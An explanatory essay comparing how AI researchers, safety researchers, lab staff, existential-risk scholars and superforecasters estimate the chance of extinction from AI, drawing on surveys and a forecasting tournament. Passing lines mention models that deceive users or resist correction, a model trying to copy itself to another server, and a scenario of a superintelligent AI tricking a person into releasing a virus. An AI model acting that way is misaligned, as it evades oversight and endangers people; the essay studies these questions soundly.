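Nobody can calculate the risk from AI, so governments and journalists have to ask for people's judgement. Five groups regularly give it. AI researchers develop and study the technology. AI safety researchers look for ways to keep it under human control. The leaders and staff of the laboratories that train the most powerful models have used systems that outsiders haven't seen. Scholars of existential risk compare AI with nuclear war, pandemics and other hazards. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Each group can show some knowledge of the risk's mechanisms, effects, probability or prevention, but none can show knowledge of all four.

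| Group | What members can show | What they cannot show | How people join |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | How AI systems learn and fail | Skill with probabilities; how governments and companies would react | Reviewers accept their papers |
| AI safety researchers | How present systems misbehave, and some ways to prevent it | Whether those methods would work on far more capable systems | They choose the subject, often because it worries them |
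| Laboratory leaders and staff | What unreleased models can do | Independence from their employer | The company hires them, and they agree to stay |
| Scholars of existential risk | The range of hazards and arguments, and sometimes the effects | A record of forecasts | A few institutes and funders support them |
| Superforecasters | Accurate probabilities up to a year or two ahead | Mechanisms, effects or prevention | They score well on other questions |

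### What published AI researchers believe

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, counts people as experts if they have published at a leading AI conference or journal. In September 2026 it released the fourth round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six such venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

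The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the mean was 18.3%. News reports often shorten the median result to a 10% chance of extinction, but a respondent could give the same answer while expecting everyone to survive under the permanent rule of machines.

The median doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2%. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a median can jump from one to the next when a few people change their minds. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If that share had been 49%, the median would have been below 10%.

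The low response rate is a more serious problem. The 51% amounts to about 760 people, or 4% of those invited, and nobody knows what the people who didn't reply would have said. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which presented the 2023 round. Only 15% of those invited had replied to that round, and the reader suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI had ignored the invitation.

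In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation doesn't mention risk, that respondents are paid, and that about 95% of those who answered a first question in 2023 reached the end. She also found that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. People with a long-standing concern about AI therefore can't have produced the result on their own.

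This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it makes the respondents look less like experts on the question. People who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave the same median as the full sample. Perhaps general knowledge of AI is enough to reach a sensible estimate. Or 5% may simply be what technically educated people say about a frightening event they can't rule out.

### How much the wording matters

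Grace, Stewart and colleagues warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack forecasting practice and knowledge of the non-technical factors. The answers support the warning. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or disempowerment. The median probability of such an outcome was 5% from AI advances in general and 10% from human inability to control AI. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. However, different people answered the two questions, and their use of round numbers may make the difference look larger than it is.

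Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In 2023, some respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, which put the 50% point 34 years away. In the latest round, the date was 2042 when the question was about all tasks and 2098 when it was about all occupations, although an occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks.

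These researchers know AI better than almost anyone, but they have also misjudged how fast it would advance. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems of the kind for which the Clay Institute offers a million dollars. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Those questions may be easier than the prize problems, but 27 years looks far too long. The error shows that contributory expertise in AI is a poor guarantee of accurate forecasts about AI, though it doesn't show that these researchers underestimate the danger.

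Surveys can also ask researchers what worries them, rather than how likely extinction is. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The response rate was 4%, lower than that of the AI Impacts survey. The two surveys' results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about false information, which they may consider almost certain. An advocate can make the profession sound alarmed or indifferent by quoting only one of them.

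### Do the unconcerned know less?

Experts on AI risk can also be defined as people who work on it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this definition for a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Nearly all of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 85% had produced at least three substantive works. Many of AI Impacts' respondents would not have qualified. Even in this group, fewer than half listed AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes as an area of expertise, although most discussion of extinction by AI is about that risk.

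The choice between the two definitions matters because people who study AI risk seem to disagree with people who build AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, which received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with eight technical concepts. Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that someone can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger of catastrophe. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

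The word "clusters" may suggest a sharper division than Field's data support. He linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents presumably hold a mixture of the two views. More than three-quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including some who also thought people overstate those risks.

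In Field's survey, respondents who were less concerned also knew less about AI safety. The survey covered eight concepts, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it. This conflicts with his table, in which 63% had at most heard the name and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The table is the better guide because it treats every concept in the same way. In it, 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The share was 43% for empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning, so unfamiliarity with a term doesn't always mean ignorance of the field.

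Field concludes that researchers need better instruction in the basic ideas of AI safety. If he is right, unconcerned researchers are confident because, like Admiral Leahy, they don't know the theory that would worry them. But familiarity with AI safety would also correlate with concern if the concern came first. People who already feared AI would read about it, learn the vocabulary and take jobs in the field, while people who considered the fear silly would have little reason to learn terms such as "coherent extrapolated volition".

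Selection of this kind can be very strong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students are worried about AI before they study it. If 30% of the worried students and 2% of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 30 worried members and 18 unworried ones. About 63% of the new members are worried, compared with 10% of all the students, even before they have learned anything about the subject. An outsider who surveyed the field would find specialists about six times as likely to be worried as students in general, and might mistake this for an effect of their knowledge.

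Field's sample can't separate the two explanations. Most of his safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, with which he was also affiliated. His percentages for respondents' careers are consistent with 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers, but every average he reports for that group is a multiple of one-seventh, so the averages probably rest on seven people. On a five-point scale, the group averaged 1.6 for the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The gap is wide, but so few people, mostly from one fellowship, can't show what a typical safety researcher thinks or why.

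The 2023 survey provides a little evidence against Field's explanation. If ignorance made researchers unconcerned, those who had hardly thought about advanced AI should have had a lower median answer than the whole sample, but they didn't. However, having thought about a subject is a weak measure of knowing it, and respondents' preference for round numbers could hide a difference. A better test would measure newcomers' concern before and after they study the arguments. It would also keep track of those who lose interest, because people who examine the case for AI risk, find it weak and return to other work seldom publish anything about it.

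Selection doesn't discredit a field by itself. Many climate scientists presumably chose their subject because they cared about the environment, but people still have good reason to trust them on warming, because temperature records and other physical measurements can show when they're wrong. Similarly, when AI safety researchers study how current models deceive users or resist correction, another team can repeat the experiment, but there is no comparable check on their estimates of the chance that a future system will kill everyone.

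### The people inside the laboratories

Staff at AI laboratories have evidence that other people lack, because they see how models behave before release, how often safety measures fail, and what managers do when a deadline approaches. Surveys include few of them. AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. Only nine of the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 4% of those who named an employer, worked for such a company.

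The public therefore hears mainly from staff who volunteer. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has interviewed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12 of the interviews. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the interviewees are not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Two of the interviewees gave estimates of the chance of human extinction: Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about half.

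Employers select for belief as well. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the mission of developing AI without a catastrophe, and attracted employees who share it. That mission would appeal less to someone who thought the danger imaginary. Beliefs also affect who stays. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk, while Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Those who remain on a safety team are therefore likely to believe both that the danger is serious and that their employer's efforts can reduce it. The second belief is convenient for the employer, and a survey of current staff would exaggerate support for that belief.

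Money is the most common reason for distrusting people who work at AI companies, but it's hard to say whether it leads them to overstate the risk or understate it. A company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world may attract investors, but it may also attract regulators, and employees who hold shares would lose money if a government stopped the work. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind honestly tells viewers of her interview to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her, but she doesn't tell them whether to adjust her estimate up or down.

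The other groups have interests too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among those whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Academic work on existential risk depends heavily on a few philanthropists who already consider the danger serious, above all the funders of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). A researcher who concluded that the risk was negligible would give these funders less reason to support their next project. Grace says that AI Impacts has found funding easy to get, and so has little incentive to please anyone. But the funding may have been easy to get because the funders wanted the subject studied.

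Of the five groups, superforecasters probably have the least at stake in the answer, because they can forecast other subjects, such as elections. The financial interests of the other groups are a reason to examine more closely what they can demonstrate. A laboratory employee can produce logs to support a claim that a model tried to copy itself to another server, but can't produce comparable evidence for a 10% chance of extinction, and working for a different employer wouldn't change that.

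### One in six

Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate from a scholar of existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and broke it down by hazard.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Man-made hazards that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
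| Other man-made hazards | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| All natural hazards together | 1 in 10,000 |

If the hazards are independent, these figures combine to about 18%, close to one in six. Without AI, the total falls to about 9%. Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%. He assumes that people will respond to the dangers, and says his figures would otherwise have been substantially higher.

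Critics object that anyone can write down such numbers, and that doing so shows no competence. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes the related objection that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Ord defends the numbers on the grounds that words are worse, because one reader may take "a serious risk" to mean one in ten and another one in a thousand. With a number, they can at least see that they disagree.

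This is a good reason to publish a number, but not a reason for anyone else to adopt it. Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI rests partly on a view he attributed to the expert community, that there is about a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. His evidence for this included AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which the answers depended on the wording of the questions. The estimate also implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such systems arrive, which is Ord's own judgement. His estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen hazards relies even more on judgement, because by definition nobody can have specialist knowledge of them.

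In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, who work in the field themselves, reviewed the methods researchers had used to quantify existential hazards, including individual opinion, surveys, extrapolation and computer models. They judged each method by its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources could use it, and its usefulness for communication and policy. They found no single best method. More worryingly, they found that people who work on existential risk often cite claims from poor applications of a method when better applications exist.

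Some widely repeated figures for extinction risk have little research behind them. A median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100 comes from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who conducted it, advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction so that he could compare present and future costs. That compounds to 9.5% over a century. A 2016 report on global catastrophic risks by the Global Challenges Foundation cited Stern's assumption alongside estimates of risk, although it was not based on a study of extinction.

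Estimates for AI may depend on one another in the same way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to language models word for word. The models' training text presumably includes Ord's book and news reports of the surveys, so someone can arrive at 10% by absorbing the debate, without any experience of the hazard. This is the difficulty with interactional expertise on extinction, and it also makes the agreement between human experts on 10% less impressive.

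The estimates also agree less than they seem to, because the questions differ. Ord's 10% covers a hundred years, and AI Impacts set no time limit in its general question. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that the chance of extinction was above 10% within a decade. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, it would reach 65% over a century. The risk might instead be concentrated in the next few years, but the three figures still shouldn't be treated as confirming a single estimate.

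### Are the scholars exaggerating?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that published estimates of existential risk are exaggerated. In a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, he looks for the evidence behind them. One of his examples is Toby Ord's estimate for climate change. Ord examines several ways warming might make the planet uninhabitable and finds none of them convincing, but still gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe. Thorstad asks where the remaining risk comes from.

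Ord can reply, as in *Probing the Improbable*, that the argument for climate change being survivable may itself be flawed. The reply is sound, but it means that the 1 in 1,000 figure measures how much Ord distrusts the available science. A climate scientist who knows the science better might reasonably distrust it less, so it would be odd to call the figure a product of expertise on climate change.

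Thorstad also finds too little published support for high estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics. A pathogen would have to reach remote communities and kill even people who isolate themselves, and he doesn't think advocates have shown in detail how that could happen. Biosecurity researchers often answer that publishing the details could help somebody carry out an attack. They may well be right, but outsiders can't tell whether a secret argument is strong, so they have to rely on the researchers' reputation for judgement when that judgement is what they are trying to assess.

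In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad questions what follows from a high estimate of extinction risk, even if it is correct. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction in each century is r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f, while later risks stay the same, raises the expected value by fv, whatever r is. Eliminating this century's risk would therefore add v, the value of one century, which is much less than the astronomical value some advocates claim.

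Anyone who wants to claim more has to argue that the danger will fall sharply after the present period. Ord believes it will, because he thinks humanity gained the power to destroy itself before it gained the wisdom to avoid doing so, and that its wisdom may yet catch up. He could be right, but the argument requires knowledge of how dangerous the world will be centuries from now, and nobody in the five groups has shown such knowledge. The model also slightly weakens the suspicion that scholars inflate the risk to attract money, since it implies that a high risk that persists makes their work no more valuable than a low one.

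Thorstad's essays are most convincing where he asks for a mechanism and finds none. They don't establish that the true risks are low, because finding flaws in the argument for a risk of 1 in 30 doesn't show that the risk is 1 in 30,000. A reader who accepts all his criticisms should trust the scholars' figures less, but still has no better ones.

### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at institutes that study existential risk, argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field represents very few people's values because few people hold all the beliefs in its dominant outlook. This outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", combines the hope that technology will transform human nature with the moral views that more happy lives make a better world and that the far future matters above all.

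Their criticism affects the probabilities as well as the ethics, because existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose people survive for a million years in peaceful farming villages and never develop advanced technology again. A scholar who hopes to settle other galaxies would count that as an existential catastrophe, but a villager might be content. Even if they assign this future the same probability, they will report different levels of existential risk, and knowledge of technology or agriculture could not settle who is right. AI Impacts' respondents face a similar choice when they decide what counts as disempowerment.

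Cremer and Kemp recommend that researchers study human extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable, use methods from established fields of risk assessment, recruit more widely and give the public a say in policy. Cremer wrote in a post accompanying the paper that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly because they feared funders would withdraw support. If researchers expect to lose funding for criticism, they will produce less of it, and readers can't tell how much criticism of the field's estimates has been withheld.

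Recruiting experts more widely would probably improve the choice of questions. Of the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* whose region is known, 79% were in North America or Europe and only two were in Africa. Researchers from other regions might notice hazards that these experts overlook, or know more about how a food shortage spreads. It's less clear that diversity would make probability estimates more accurate. The case for consulting the public is much stronger when the question is how much risk to accept, as Kent argued about the colliders.

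### Is anyone on home ground?

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gave a name to Leahy's kind of mistake in a 2019 article, *Epistemic Trespassing*. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgement in another where they lack expertise. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace, did this when he promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne says an expert needs both enough of the relevant evidence and the skill to interpret it. Pauling was an extremely skilled chemist, but cancer researchers better understood what clinical trials could show.

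Experts who trespass on another field often don't realize they are doing it. Ballantyne explains that a person needs some knowledge of the other field to see how much of it they are missing, and that success in their own field makes them less inclined to check. Trespassers usually defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over, which is sometimes true, as it was for the atmospheric scientists who raised the possibility of a nuclear winter.

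Most questions about existential risk are what Ballantyne calls hybridised questions, which nobody can answer with the evidence and skills of one field. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, an organisation that writes scenarios about advanced AI, told Scripps News that a superintelligent system could trick a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in both biology and computer science, replied that making a virus depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that an attempt would more likely fail. Xing's training in biology covers the laboratory work, but Larsen's scenario also depends on how persuasive a future AI would be and how much it could learn from failed attempts, which a biologist can't determine. To estimate the chance of extinction, either of them would also have to judge how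 the virus would spread and how governments would react.

By this standard, everyone who gives a probability of human extinction is trespassing on some field outside their expertise. An AI researcher has to make judgments about politics, and a philosopher has to make them about AI. Laboratory leaders know their own plans but have to guess their competitors'. Ballantyne recommends that such people become less confident and work with those who have the missing knowledge. He doesn't recommend silence, which would leave questions that span several fields to the people least aware of the limits of their expertise.

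Scholars of existential risk can answer that they specialise in these connections between fields, and that somebody has to study them full time. This is a fair claim for the questions they have worked on longest, such as how hazards interact or which safeguards would work against several at once. But this work gives them no special authority on whether a particular AI system can deceive its makers, for which they depend on safety researchers. It also doesn't make them good at estimating probabilities. The 2022 tournament's organisers recruited specialists partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and couldn't ask them for a record of accurate forecasts because hardly any had one.

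Superforecasters are outside their own field on every hazard they are asked about. They are more used to this than the specialists are, because they earned their scores by forecasting coups, elections and currency crises that they had often known little about a week before. But on those questions they could read what specialists had learned from earlier cases, and they soon found out whether they had trusted the right specialists.

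## What happened when specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions?

In the summer of 2021, Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger applied for a grant to have specialists and superforecasters estimate the same existential risks. Toby Ord had published his table of risks the year before, and people were claiming to have foreseen the COVID-19 pandemic. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group how likely such events were. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The specialists estimated a probability of human extinction by 2100 six times as high as the superforecasters did, and the gap barely narrowed over four months of argument.

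### How the tournament worked

The organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from a bad effect to the death of everyone. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Scott Alexander points out on his blog Astral Codex Ten that perhaps nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe by this definition. The Black Death killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

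Everyone estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive training run of an AI model would cost by 2024. In the first of four stages, they worked alone. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. In the third, the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their estimates at every stage and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words.

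The organisers set aside money to reward accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030. A payment in 2100 would not motivate anyone, so on the long-range questions they paid people for correctly predicting other participants' answers. They also gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. But the published estimates of extinction are mainly participants' own beliefs, which they were not paid for. Alexander considered whether superforecasters had given low numbers because no one can collect a prize after an extinction. He decided that this could not explain much, because at such low probabilities, forecasting survival more confidently would hardly improve anyone's score.

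### Where the two groups disagreed

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

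The specialists' figures for AI and nuclear war each come only from specialists on that hazard, while their figures for all causes come from all the specialists.

Karger points to the last row, where the two groups almost agreed. If specialists exaggerated every small number, they would have exaggerated this one too. He thinks people agree more easily when they have data on past cases, as they do for asteroids and volcanoes. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that either group is good at estimating small risks. Both could have looked up the same published rate, and they would then agree whether or not it was correct.

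Forecasters disagreed much more within each group than the two medians did. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some superforecasters answered zero. The 29 AI specialists' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, apart from two very low answers. So a reader who decides to trust one group still has to choose among widely different estimates.

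Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Karger suspects that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. He admits he can't distinguish this from general optimism or pessimism, or from a belief that the risks are connected, as they would be if AI made biological weapons easier to build.

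The groups disagreed much less about when advanced AI would arrive than about its consequences. The median specialist expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

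A survey after the tournament allows a rough check on how much the timing of AI explains. Participants had to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the world about as much. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians of those who replied.

| Probability of extinction | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
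|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, no assumption about AGI | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2 |

Giving both groups a date for AGI's arrival only reduced the ratio between their estimates from about nine to six, so they did not disagree mainly about when AGI will arrive. Their estimates were much closer when the forecast period was extended by a century. The superforecasters apparently thought that AGI could lead to extinction but would take much longer to do so than the specialists expected. The comparison is rough because the survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had.

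When the organisers asked specialists and superforecasters to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the hazards, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing precautions. A funder with a little money to add might therefore get the same advice from either group, even though one group's estimate of the probability of extinction by AI is eight times the other's.

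Other decisions do depend on which group is right. Karger mentions a study by the economist Matt Clancy of whether scientific progress does more good than harm. Its results changed considerably depending on whose forecasts Clancy used. Karger advises people whose conclusions depend on this choice to be less sure of them. He also warns against settling on a number between the two groups' estimates, because the true risk may be above or below both.

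### Who the specialists were

The organisers wrote to universities, companies and think tanks, asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on, and received about 500 applications. Analysts used each applicant's publications and work history to decide who was a specialist. Eighty-nine superforecasters and 80 specialists took part. Hadshar reverses these numbers, but her table has 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI, so more than 80 superforecasters must have taken part.

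About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many have long considered existential risk, especially from AI, a priority. Part of the gap between specialists and superforecasters may therefore be a difference between people inside and outside this movement, though we can't tell from the medians how large that part is.

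Karger calls the specialists a convenience sample and says they were younger than the people usually thought of as experts. He can imagine selection in both directions. The most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to spend months forecasting one. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because the experts were simply wrong and they would rather do crossword puzzles or read. Without such refusals, the gap might have been even wider.

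Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, later wrote that he had noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying that he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he dealt with. He saw only a fraction of the participants, so he may have missed the best ones. If he is right, the tournament's specialists were better informed than journalists or politicians, but perhaps not by much.

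### Four months of argument

The organisers had hoped that the two groups would learn from each other. During the tournament, the specialists' median forecast for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight on the change, because the forecasts were no longer independent once participants had talked to one another. News may also have affected the forecasts, and 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger doubts that those who left would have changed their minds much, but nobody can check that.

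Some of the discussion was poor. Karger, who read along as an administrator, remembers an exchange that got no further than a specialist basing a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replying that this was one random philosopher's opinion. On other questions, people revised their forecasts after their opponents pointed out facts they had overlooked.

Participants who later discussed the tournament online blamed the format. One said that he spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, and that replies often came more than a week later, when the reasoning was no longer fresh. He had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread people's attention over dozens of questions, when a few mattered most, such as how suddenly AI might surpass human ability. He made some progress with a man who found it mysterious how an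 AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but suspected that the man had other doubts they never discussed.

### Did the best judges of other people see less danger?

Participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. For extinction by AI by 2100, the median estimate was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of specialists, which was less than a tenth of the figure for AI specialists as a whole. If people who understand others' views are also better at judging the future, this is a reason to prefer the low estimates.

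Hadshar gives a less flattering explanation. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally good at predicting specialists' answers. The superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and many of them had been discussing forecasts with each other for years. Also, the top fifth of specialists contained just five people.

Participants could also have scored well without any insight, because people commonly assume that others share their views. Someone who believes the risk is 0.3% and assumes that others roughly agree will be nearly right about the superforecasters, while someone who believes it is 20% and assumes that others roughly agree will be badly wrong. Low estimates would then go with high scores whatever the true risk is.

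### Percentages or odds

The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public online. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI by the same date. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the specialists. Karger's first thought was that asking random people on the internet would have done just as well.

The organisers then asked the same people to answer the questions in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", after showing them eight or ten unlikely events with their known probabilities. The median estimate for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Both fell by a factor of more than half a million, although nobody had learned anything new about AI or any other hazard.

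The examples may have taught people what a small probability is, which would make their second answers better. Karger thinks known examples can help. He asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000.

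But the low answers on extinction can't be taken literally either. The public's second estimate of the risk from all causes was about 600 times lower than the roughly 1 in 25,000 that specialists and superforecasters gave for natural causes alone. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely.

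People may do the same with percentages, treating 1% as the smallest respectable answer. Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at around 15%. So survey answers of 5% or 10% for extinction may reflect the numbers people find natural more than what they would be willing to bet.

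The organisers didn't try the second format on the specialists or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because specialists already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the estimates, because both groups answered in the same format. But the format may affect the groups differently, since superforecasters use small probabilities more often and may be less reluctant to go below 1%.

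### Which group was more accurate?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate on these questions as specialists answering in their own fields. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, with a typical score 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, equivalent to about the third percentile.

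Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

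Four questions asked how soon AI systems would reach a high score on a test or win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI advanced faster than either the specialists or the superforecasters expected, and the superforecasters underestimated its progress more.

| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
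|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same improvement in language models affected all four questions, so they are far from independent. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. If we treat them as one question, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1. That favours the specialists on the speed of AI but is nowhere near enough to show that they are better forecasters in general.

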